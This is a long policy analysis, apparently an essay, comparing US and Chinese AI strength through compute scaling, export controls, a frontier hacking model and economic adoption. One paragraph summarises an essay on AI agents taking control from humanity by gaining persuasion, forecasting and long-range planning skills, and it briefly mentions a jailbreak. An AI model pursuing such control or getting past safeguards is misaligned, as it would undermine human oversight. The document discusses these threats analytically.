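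Accuracy can also be measured in nines. A system that is right 99% of the time has two nines, and one that is right 99.99% of the time has four. Going from two to four adds less than a percentage point of accuracy, but it cuts the errors in a million transactions from 10,000 to 100. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute, and a 16-fold compute advantage removes about 35% of errors, whatever the starting accuracy. A buyer who can tolerate some mistakes will stop noticing that advantage as accuracy rises, but a bank that pays for each mistake may not.

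Fogelson and colleagues also derive both kinds of gap from a single trend, using METR's time horizon. Their follower keeps spending what a frontier developer spent in March 2023, and the leader's spending grows 3-fold a year. Because both still benefit from shared progress, the follower moves along the leader's path at about 55% of its speed. Their constants give these results:

| Years after March 2023 | Leader's spending relative to follower's | One-hour task: leader | One-hour task: follower | 50% horizon: leader | 50% horizon: follower |
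|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12% | 12% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 9 | 51% | 29% | 64 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 4 | 81 | 89% | 56% | 11 hours | 80 minutes |
| 6 | 729 | 98% | 80% | 123 hours | 5 hours |
| 8 | 6,561 | 99.8% | 92% | 1,300 hours | 18 hours |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.97% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

On the one-hour task, the gap peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years and falls below 3 points after ten. The gap in time horizon grows from zero to about 14,000 hours over the same ten years, and the lag grows from 11 months after two years to four and a half years after ten. The paper presents these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. They assume the leader's horizon doubles every seven months. Recent measurements show faster doubling, and at that pace both the peak and the convergence would come sooner.

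Chinese developers are in a better position than this follower, because their compute is growing too. If the ratio stayed at 16, the gap would close faster on a bounded benchmark but stay the same size on a metric that rises with the logarithm of compute, as the ECI roughly does.

### What could keep the gap open

The model assumes that everyone shares progress in algorithms. Suppose instead that the leader keeps some methods secret, so that its algorithms still improve 2.8-fold a year but the follower's improve only 1.5-fold. The follower then moves at 29% of the leader's speed instead of 55%, and takes about 19 years instead of 10 to reach 97% on the one-hour task. The two still converge in the long run if any progress reaches the follower. Leaders may also gain an advantage by using their own models for research, which the Council on Foreign Relations suggests may already be widening the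 American lead.

**Changes in spending.** Leaders can keep raising their spending only if revenue grows enough to pay for it. If spending grew more slowly, the compute gap would widen less or shrink. Fogelson and colleagues prove that replacing exponential growth in compute with growth as a power of time does not change any metric's classification, though convergence takes longer. A general slowdown would also make a given ratio correspond to a longer lag. If effective compute grew 6-fold a year instead of 15-fold, a 16-fold ratio would correspond to a lag of about 19 months.

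If rewards are winner-takes-all, as when a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, a lead of a hundredth of a point can be worth as much as a lead of thirty points. The theorem does not cover such rewards because they depend on several developers' performance at once. The leader could keep winning even on a meek metric where its advantage has almost vanished. This effect is weaker when the buyer's evaluation is noisy, as with a short test or a judgment by impression, because two nearly equal models will then each win about half the time.

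A follower that has caught up on one task can still be far behind on a harder one. With the same constants, the gap peaks at 47 points after nearly five years on a four-hour task, and at 66 points after about seven years on a 40-hour task. The follower needs almost 16 years to reach 97% on the 40-hour task. Because evaluators keep moving to harder tests, a leader can keep a large lead on current tests while its lead on every old one disappears.

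Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to the fixed amount that models can learn from human text. Reinforcement learning lets models learn from their own attempts, including skills that appear in no text, and the researchers are unsure whether their result applies to it. If it does not, a compute advantage could matter for much longer than ten years, particularly in contests where each side looks for situations the other has not learned to handle.

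## Strategic advantage: total compute or the most capable model

The United States has more chips than China and better models, so it leads on both measures. Which lead matters more affects what a government should protect. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced export rules that could let Chinese companies buy 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to a CNAS estimate reported by Ostrovsky (2026), in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*. Those chips would add about 45% to China's estimated 2 million H100e. If the compute of its leading labs rose by the same proportion and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, the lag between the two countries' best models would shrink by only

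12 × ln(1.45) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 1.6 months

The same sale is large for an analyst who counts total compute and small for one who compares the best models.

### The case for total compute

In April 2025 Lennart Heim, who led research on compute at RAND, predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would probably equal American ones within the year, but argued that this would matter less than people feared. He pointed out that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country short of chips can concentrate what it has on one excellent model. He compared such a country to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can build a flagship product but can't build many. The manufacturer has higher costs per unit and little capacity left for trying new products.

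On this view, whatever the quality of China's best model, a shortage of chips means Chinese developers can run fewer experiments, the country can support fewer AI companies, and those companies can serve fewer customers at home and abroad. Heim describes AI systems as "virtual employees", whose number depends on the compute available to run them. He put the American advantage in compute at roughly ten to one, which would give the United States about ten times as many AI workers for jobs such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research.

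Some Chinese executives describe the same problem. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that daily demand already took up most of his company's capacity, while OpenAI and others put enormous resources into next-generation research, according to Inc. Russia, which cites the South China Morning Post. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

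CNAS (2025) argues that extra compute allows more experiments, which lead to better models and cheaper training, and that this cycle makes it harder for other countries to catch up. It therefore expected the gap between American and Chinese models to widen. Chinese models' lag on Epoch AI's index has fluctuated since 2023 without a clear upward trend, so either any such cycle has been weak so far or distillation has offset it.

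### Why the United States restricts chips

American policy treated compute as the most useful point of control before Heim wrote. Buchanan (2019), in *Export Control Reform Implementation*, told a Senate committee that machine learning depends on a triad of algorithms, data and computing power. He doubted that export controls could do much about the first two. Researchers usually published their algorithms, and governments had mostly failed to control the export of computer code. Companies already had reasons to guard their data, and governments had better tools than export controls for protecting it, such as classification. Because chips are physical goods, Buchanan recommended controls on hardware and probably on the machines that make it. He warned that these controls would work only if allies joined, because much of the expertise was outside the United States.

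Buchanan developed the framework in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (2020). In a *Foreign Affairs* article the same year, which CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* excerpts, he called advanced compute "a powerful point of leverage between nations". He joined the White House in 2021 and helped prepare the export controls of October 2022. A month before they took effect, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

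CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as meant to limit China's pursuit of advanced AI, with semiconductors only a means to that end. Buchanan gives a broader account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview. He recalls that officials justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and that the policy made sense without any assumption about very powerful AI.

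The first version of the controls had a large gap that let Nvidia keep selling China slightly slower chips, including the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* reports that the US Commerce Department judged these chips nearly as good for training AI models. The government extended the controls to many more chips in October 2023. Heim describes a second failure, in which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC unknowingly produced about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company, enough for the equivalent of about a million H100s.

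Heim argues that export controls affect a whole industry more than a single training run, so one strong Chinese model is not evidence that they have failed. This is reasonable, but it makes the controls harder to evaluate, because supporters need other evidence, such as fewer experiments or delayed releases. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report from November 2026 that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. Heim predicted this kind of effect, but the report concerns only one company.

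The compute advantage could last for several years. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying these ratios gives Nvidia a little over 200 times Huawei's compute production in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. Huawei would therefore close much less of the gap than the memory figures alone suggest. These ratios compare only the two companies' output, and China also buys, smuggles and rents American chips.

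### Does ten times the compute mean ten times the workers?

Heim's comparison assumes that both countries use their chips equally well. The number of AI workers a country can run is roughly

AI workers = total compute × share in use ÷ compute needed per worker

If one country has ten times as much compute as another but uses only 40% of it, while the other uses 80%, its advantage in compute used falls to five to one. Idle chips are a problem on both sides. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes China's allocation of AI chips to companies as inefficient. In late 2026, after the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, data centres elsewhere in Asia had more capacity than they could rent out, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware.

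Chips also differ in how easily developers can use them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Heim estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which would use more electricity and be harder to coordinate. An H100e count adjusts for differences in speed but not for the software, so it probably understates the American advantage.

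The compute needed per worker falls as algorithms improve. If both countries benefit equally, the ratio between them stays at ten to one. That ratio matters less only when the amount of useful work is limited. For example, if translating all of a government's intercepted messages takes 2% of the leader's compute, it takes 20% of the compute of a follower with a tenth as much, and both can do it. For open-ended work, such as AI research, IAPS argues that developers use any compute they save for larger models and more users, so they never have enough. IAPS also rejects the idea that scarcity helps companies by forcing them to be efficient, arguing that if it did, countries would be trying to keep AI chips out and companies would be selling theirs.

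Finally, ten times as many AI workers can be worth much less than ten times as much if there is too little demand for their output. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), estimates that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. In their view, this output has not yet changed the foundations of national power, because the models are not capable enough or people have not learned how to use them.

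Revenue is a rough measure of how much people want the output. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. But this understates Chinese use. Chinese developers give away many of their best models, and more than 1,100 language models compete in a price war, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis reported by Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. For now, demand exceeds supply in both countries. Lin described Alibaba's shortage, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) concludes that chip production limits how fast American companies can expand. While that lasts, a country that gets more chips will use them.

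### The case for the most capable model

More copies of a model don't help if none of them can do the task. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result on ExploitBench, and ten times as many attempts might still have produced few or no successes.

Pruet and colleagues argue that the first developer to reach one important level of capability will probably be the first to reach many, because models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together. They argue that this could matter to a government.

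One source of strategic advantage is faster science. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. Several countries rely on hard-to-find submarines for their nuclear deterrent. This example is an illustration, and there are few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

A more capable model could also give a state an advantage in intelligence gathering. Another state may keep a scientific discovery secret, as British intelligence did with public-key cryptography for years before academics published it. A sufficiently capable model could rediscover such a secret without any spying.

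The paper also describes an advantage in planning. In a military operation, a move may look good for several steps and turn out to be a trap only later. A side that can plan further ahead can set traps that its opponent can't see. More compute helps, but better judgement can help much more. Suppose a planner considers three options at each step. Looking ten steps ahead means examining 3^10, or about 59,000, sequences. Ten times the compute adds only about two steps. A better model that can safely discard one of the three options each time could look almost 16 steps ahead with the original compute. The weaker model would need over 600 times as much compute to match it. Real planning is less tidy, but the example shows how a better model can help more than many more chips.

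The leader also has more influence over the pace of AI development. In the paper's simplest scenario, the leading country can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity, while the other can only wait or try to sabotage the leader's AI. If AI improves gradually, the follower has little reason to attempt sabotage because it loses little by waiting. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, the lead is more valuable, but the follower also has more reason to attempt sabotage.

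OpenAI sells frontier models and benefits if governments think having the best one is important. But the paper presents most of these effects as open questions and says that a nation could also weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI.

### Inputs that are easily mistaken for capability

If the best model matters most, an assessor should measure it directly. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in December 2026 that many people instead infer China's position from its talent, electricity and data. Qian thinks this leads them to mistake resources for useful capabilities and the Chinese government's stated ambitions for achievements.

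**Talent.** China trains many researchers, and some prominent ones have returned from the United States. But Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Ostrovsky reports that the share of top AI researchers working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, and that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1 had never left China to study or work. These findings can both be true because Qian's figure covers people who had already moved to the United States, while more of the next generation may never leave China.

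**Electricity.** China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that China generates less per person. The second point is weak, because a data centre needs spare power nearby, not high generation per person. Qian's better argument is that electricity can't replace missing chips. Cheap power does make it easier to run inefficient chips, such as those at Huawei's Horinger site. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Ostrovsky that energy is the input on which the United States is least competitive. Electricity would matter much more if China got more chips, but that is less likely during a slowdown of limited length, which is the case Qian is considering.

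**Data.** China's government has access to large amounts of data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and the country's largest platforms block outsiders from collecting their data. Developers in both countries therefore pre-train mostly on the same Western internet. Post-training needs specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is at an early stage.

Patent counts can mislead in the same way. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Chinese applicants received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, compared with 12.1% for Americans, but China's best models were still months behind American ones.

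Qian's warning applies to compute too. Chips are a tighter constraint than electricity or data, but China's lag is still only slightly more than half as long as the compute ratio implies.

### Can anyone use a lead of months?

A country gains from a better model only after putting it to use. The time during which it has an ability that its rival lacks is

exclusive period = lag + rival's time to put the model to use − leader's time to put it to use

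Suppose the rival's model arrives seven months after the leader's. If the leader's armed forces need 18 months to start using a new model and the rival's need 12, the leader has exclusive use of the ability for only one month. If the rival's need 10 months, the rival will use the ability first. A short lead can therefore give no advantage to an institution that adopts technology slowly.

A lead of a few months could matter in cybersecurity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model studied security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. A defender with a better model could find such flaws months before attackers have a model of the same quality. The head start helps only if the repaired software reaches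 users during that time.

A country keeps some gains from an AI lead, such as a weapon design or a stolen secret, after its rival catches up, but it can quickly lose its place in the rankings. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September. 80,000 Hours expects China to match Claude Mythos, the first model to raise serious national security concerns, within months.

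Supporters of the frontier argument can reply that the leader keeps advancing. If its lead stays at seven months, it always has some abilities that its rival lacks, even though it has each one to itself for only seven months. A lead could also grow if the best models speed up AI research. That is why David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that "every month counts" when the American lead was six to nine months. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin questions the stronger belief that the first country to build AGI will win a permanent advantage. China's lag has so far stayed within a range of months, so there is little evidence that a lead compounds on its own.

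### Did Chinese models catch up in 2025?

Heim's prediction was mostly wrong. OpenAI released o3 in the same month as Heim's essay, and by December 2025 no Chinese model had passed it on Epoch AI's index. In January 2026 Heim told Ostrovsky that the United States was clearly leading on most metrics, and that he would expect a larger gap without distillation.

Heim's prediction seems to fit the Arena results better. Stanford HAI found that American and Chinese models had traded the lead there several times since early 2025. But R1 nearly tied OpenAI's o1 two months before Heim wrote, and the American lead had widened by March 2026.

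Later results depend heavily on the test. In October 2026, according to Mint, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3%, based on LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. In November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for China's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the Artificial Analysis index. A change in the index had lowered Chinese models' scores slightly, but it can't explain most of the 18-point difference. Both results are from late 2026, so neither can show that a prediction about 2025 was right.

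The failed prediction doesn't refute Heim's main argument that equal models would not bring equal power. Nobody has been able to test that argument, because the models did not become equal. But China's short lag supports his view that a country with a limited supply of chips can build very good models.

The result weakens Heim's separation between a country's best model and its total compute. Developers find better training methods by running experiments, and Heim himself said that China could run fewer of them. A shortage of compute should therefore hold back a country's best model as well as limit how widely the country can use it. If so, total compute is also an early sign of who will have the best model. Distillation partly hides this connection, which should become clearer if American companies succeed in preventing distillation.

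### When each measure is the right one

The choice depends on how much better the leading model is at the task in question. Suppose country A has ten times as much compute as country B, but B has the better model. With equal costs per attempt, A can make 10 million attempts in the time B makes 1 million:

| Type of task | A's success rate | B's success rate | A's successes | B's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
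| Routine | 90% | 95% | 9,000,000 | 950,000 |
| Difficult | 4% | 40% | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| At the frontier | 0.1% | 10% | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Country A is far ahead on routine work, while B is far ahead at the frontier. They are equal when B's success rate is ten times A's, because A has ten times as much compute. The table applies when failures take little effort to recognise. If a person has to find each failure, the better model has a larger advantage.

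Total compute is the better measure when both sides have models that are good enough for the work, the work can be divided among many copies, and there is more of it than either side can do. Customer service and routine programming are examples. Total compute is also better for comparisons over several years, since today's best model will be obsolete by then and a large stock of chips can train its successors. But the chips have to be available to the people who need them. For a crisis, Pruet and colleagues propose measuring Compute Mobilization Latency, the time from a government's decision to use a country's compute for a national purpose until that capacity is ready.

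The most capable model is a better measure of strategic advantage than total compute when weaker models fail no matter how often they try and a single success is enough, as with finding a flaw in an important computer system. The user must also be able to act on that success before the rival catches up.

Open-weight models make total compute more important. Once a model that is good enough for a task is free to download, countries differ mainly in how many copies they can run. *Kimi and Xi*, a July 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, discusses why compute ratios may matter more than the capability gap.

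Which model is best also depends on whether the user needs open weights. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford points out that some users need to run a model on their own equipment without the developer's permission. For them, a Chinese open-weight model may be the most capable one available, even if an American company offers a better model only through its own service.

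An assessor can combine the two measures by deciding how good a model has to be for the task, then comparing how much work each country can do with models at or above that level. Pruet and colleagues suggest a similar statistic, National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. If only one country has a good enough model, the other's rate is zero however many chips it owns, and the useful number is how many months it will take to catch up.

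## Strategic advantage: single capabilities or wide adoption

A country can have the most chips and the best general model and still lack a strategic advantage. Some analysts think a model's skill in one domain, such as breaking into computer networks, can matter more than its general capability. Others think the advantage goes to whichever country uses AI most widely, no matter who built it.

### Weapons that need little compute

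Gupta and Reddie argue that American policy began with the reasonable claim that compute limits who can build frontier models, then shifted to the claim that compute indicates how dangerous a system is. The Commerce Department's "diffusion framework" of January 2025 used training compute to decide which models needed export controls. Within four months the department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the government authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think the policy was easy to reverse because nobody had defined the use of AI it was meant to prevent, so officials had no way to judge whether a sale made that use more likely.

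One definition of AI weaponisation covers the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict. It also covers any system that can already do this or materially help someone do it, whatever its developer intended. Compute is not part of the definition. A crop-monitoring model is excluded if it would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets.

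The military argument rests on the cost of destroying a target. Suppose a $1,000 drone hits its target 10% of the time, so each hit costs $10,000. If a small recognition model raises the hit rate to 50%, each hit costs $2,000, and a thousand drones destroy 500 targets instead of 100. An adversary can get this benefit without matching American chips or language models. Besides the small models in Ukraine, Gupta and Reddie cite *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Training such a model depends much more on having the right images than on compute. However, the dataset's existence doesn't establish that anyone has used it to build a working weapon.

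Gupta and Reddie argue that a compute threshold is an unstable substitute for testing what a system can do, but they do not claim that compute is irrelevant. Their argument works best for targeting and drones and is weaker for hacking, where the strongest systems that evaluators tested in 2026 were large general models.

### A few strategically useful skills

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay about the risk that AI agents could take control from humanity, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents. These would be better than the best groups of people at real-world strategy. The essay lists three kinds of skill: predicting how people and groups will behave, social skills such as persuasion and coalition building, and planning over years while adapting to change. An agent with these skills would not need to be good at everything, because it could pay or persuade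 people to do things it could not do itself, such as solving a Rubik's Cube.

The same reasoning could apply to states, since a government whose AI system forecast its rivals' decisions unusually well would gain even if the system were poor at chemistry. But each of the three skills is broad, and the essay accepts that strategic skill isn't a single capability. A system with all three might be close to general anyway. The skills are also hard to measure, because a five-year plan takes five years to score, while a computer can score a hacking task in seconds. The essay concedes that its threshold still needs to be more precise.

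### Claude Mythos as a test case

Hacking is the one strategic skill that has been measured well, and it became a political issue in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* reports that Anthropic had found thousands of these flaws and that 99% still had no defence when the model was announced. Anthropic engineers without security training could ask the model for a way into a system in the evening and have a working attack the next morning. Anthropic limited access to a consortium, Project Glasswing, whose members were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

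In the Financial Times opinion article *China's own Mythos is coming*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that a single capability can be decisive. An attacker with the better model can find flaws that the defender doesn't know about, but a defender who gets the better model first can patch them. McGuire therefore saw China's lag of about seven months as the time the United States had to secure its networks, and thought that stricter controls on chips, chipmaking tools and access to American models could extend the lead to 18 months or more.

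The article gives no calculation for the 18 months, but the lag formula gives an idea of what it would take. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, lengthening the lag by 11 months means increasing China's disadvantage by a factor of

15^(11 ÷ 12) ≈ 12

The Institute for Progress estimates that ending distillation might provide a factor of about 4. Controls on buying, smuggling and renting chips would have to provide the remaining factor of 3, which is possible only if nearly every measure on McGuire's list works.

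Small Wars Journal (2026) expected Mythos to lead to continuous low-level intrusion into the networks and logistics on which American forces depend, rather than a decisive strike. The advantage would go to the force that can keep operating when its systems are unreliable. For McGuire, the lag is the most important number, while Small Wars Journal gives more weight to how quickly an organisation can repair its systems and how well it works without them.

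Defenders are probably limited more by how fast they can fix flaws than by how fast they can find them. Goldstein quotes a cybersecurity investor who says discovery is accelerating while remediation "still moves at human speed". Power plants and water systems often run old software that their operators can't easily update. If a model finds 1,000 serious flaws a month and engineers can fix only 200, a better model that finds 2,000 would not raise the number fixed.

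Governments reacted quickly. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) links Mythos and similar models to two decisions. In May, the United States and China said they would reopen an AI safety dialogue paused since 2024. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let government agencies test models for 30 days before release. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon then warned the White House about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Anthropic's Claude Fable. On 12 June the White House put Fable and Mythos under export controls that applied to all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both models.

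Anthropic was not the only company with this ability for long. In April, Goldstein relayed reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic, but by May GPT-5.5 had performed about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. The American lead over China lasted longer, and Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models in July. Mythos is good evidence that a single capability can change government policy within weeks, but weak evidence that it can give a country a lasting advantage.

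### Are general models absorbing specialised work?

Mythos also complicates the view that specialised systems matter most, because it is a general-purpose model. Goldstein writes that it developed its hacking skill without any direction from Anthropic's engineers. This fits the "Bitter Lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which Gupta and Reddie discuss. Sutton argues that, over long periods, general methods that can use more computation outperform methods built on specialised human insight. If that continues, a rising general index is an early warning of dangerous specific skills, and compute becomes a better indicator of them too. However, the lack of direction shouldn't be overstated, because AI companies train their models heavily on code, and finding a flaw takes many of the same skills as fixing one.

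Specialised models still have a cost advantage. Nvidia researchers argue that small models can do most of the routine subtasks in systems of AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by Ngor Luong, a staff analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

But developers often build the small models from general ones. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance made by further training a general model from Alibaba. Better general models can lead to better specialised ones, so the two kinds compete less than people in the debate suggest. The exceptions are tasks with rare or secret data, such as images of naval radar, and devices too small to run a model built from a general one.

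The benchmarks Gupta and Reddie propose could identify these exceptions, because each would fix the operating conditions and hardware as well as the data and the measure of success. Repeating them every year would show whether general models are closing the gap.

### The case for adoption

Kahl and Mitre conclude that if rivals can copy a capability within months, the advantage may depend on who puts it to use. They count five races between the United States and China. The United States leads the first, the race to innovate, but they consider its lead fragile. The second is to use AI in military and intelligence agencies, where American agencies lack early access to the latest models and buy slowly. The third is to use it across the economy. American companies excel in software, but China leads in installing industrial robots and has "dark factories" that run without workers. The fourth is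 to supply the chips, data centres and standards on which other countries build. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which Kahl and Mitre want both countries to avoid.

Kyle Chan writes in a Brookings commentary that Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Efficiency helps adoption by letting models run on cheaper machines, perhaps even personal devices. For example, storing a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory they need. Physical integration means putting AI into products such as robotaxis, delivery drones and phones. ByteDance and ZTE sell a phone whose assistant can operate other apps for its owner, though such phones have had trouble getting access to major apps such as WeChat. Chan testified to Congress that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal.

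Luong explains how wide use could feed back into better AI through two loops:

1. In the digital loop, Chinese companies release open models, other developers adapt them, and the companies learn from the results. DeepSeek, for example, built one of its smaller reasoning models on Alibaba's Qwen.
2. In the physical loop, factories and logistics companies use adapted models, and their operations generate data that nobody could collect from the web. Developers use the data to improve the models, which makes further uses possible.

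American export controls restrict the chips used to train frontier models, so they mainly affect the digital loop. A small inspection model running in a factory does not need those chips.

There is limited evidence for the physical loop. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where data from cameras helped AI improve quality inspection, cutting repair rates by 20% and saving about $140,000 a year. That is useful for one factory, but it does not show that the data led to models that foreign competitors couldn't match. Luong also cites Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who described China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered". Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, raise a different problem, a cycle of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices, which would limit what factories gain from producing more.

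JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) presents the American focus on the frontier and the Chinese focus on deployment as two theories of how countries win. According to Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the choice between them depends on whether breakthroughs compound and are hard to copy. If they do, it makes sense to prioritise the frontier, and if not, to prioritise spreading existing systems. China's lag of months and the quick spread of Mythos-level hacking capability among American companies favour the second assumption so far.

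### How use turns into national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has worked out the historical mechanism behind the adoption argument. Ding's book deals with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses across most of the economy and make other technologies more useful. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a roundtable review of the book, with a reply by Ding.

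Ding argues that a general-purpose technology changes the balance of power in stages. After the technology is invented, possibly abroad, a country's schools, universities and professional associations train many ordinary engineers to apply it. Ding calls these institutions skill infrastructure. The engineers adapt the technology to one industry after another, productivity rises across the economy, and the country grows faster than its rivals for decades.

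Adopting a technology widely can add more to a country's output than using it very well in a few industries. Suppose country A uses a technology to raise output by 30% in industries that make up 10% of its economy. Its total output rises by 3%. Country B uses the same technology less well and gains only 12%, but in industries that make up 60% of its economy, so its total output rises by 7.2%.

Ding's main cases follow this pattern. Germany made celebrated breakthroughs in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes through many industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

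On AI, Ding disagrees with the analysts who credit China with an advantage in adoption. According to ChinaTalk's summary, Ding claims that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is better at innovating than at spreading innovations, and is therefore less likely to sustain its rise than its patents and papers suggest. In a March 2025 podcast, CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025), Ding said that China puts innovation first. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since Ding said this before the Chinese government made wide adoption the centre of its AI policy with its "AI+" initiative in August 2025. The evidence also differs, as Luong and JPMorganChase stress government plans, open models and factories, while Ding stresses software engineers and how far companies have adopted digital technology.

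One reviewer, Daniel Drezner, points out that the theory explains the past better than the present, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. The benefits may also take a generation to arrive, longer than politicians plan for. A seven-month lead in models is only about 2% of 25 years. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask how to tell, before the results are in, which institutions will spread a technology well. Otherwise an analyst can simply label the winner's schools effective. Ding accepts that the book does not specify this, and suggests that decentralised systems may respond better to changing demand for skills.

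David Kang thinks population explains more. Japan was too small to catch the United States, while China, with four times the population, needs only a quarter of American output per person to have an economy of the same size. Ding replies that national power depends on efficiency as well as size. Japan's economy reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, a larger share than the roughly 65% China has now, so Japan was a real challenger.

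In testimony to a Senate committee, Ding (2023) said that the case for adoption applied mainly to economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. Mythos could affect security in one of those other ways, since a single zero-day can give an attacker access to a network immediately, whatever share of the country's firms use AI. The case for single capabilities and the case for adoption therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of advantage that arrive at different speeds.

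### What adoption figures measure

One of the reviewers, the historian Victor Seow, asked who decides what counts as successful uptake. That matters when comparing the United States and China, because the three surveys compared in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* each produced a different result on which country is ahead. The table also includes counts of robots and open models.

| Measure | What it counts | China | United States |
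|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Factory robots, 2024 | Robots in operation | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |
| Open models, to 2025 | Models in Epoch AI's database | 337 | 622 |

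The SAS survey is closest to an announcement, because an organisation can say that it uses generative AI when only one team is running a trial. The same survey put the United States slightly ahead in "fully implementing" it. McKinsey's headline figures combine people who regularly use AI only for work with those who use it for both work and personal purposes. In Greater China the shares were 25% and 31%, while in North America they were 15% and 42%. The totals of 56% and 57% may be so close because they count everyone who uses AI at work.

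Microsoft's estimate is closer to real use because it counts people who use AI, not companies that report a policy. But Microsoft derives it largely from usage data on its own products, adjusted for market share, and could easily miss people who use Chinese apps on Chinese phones. The percentages imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, so China has more users even though a smaller share of its people use AI. The share matters more for Ding's argument about productivity.

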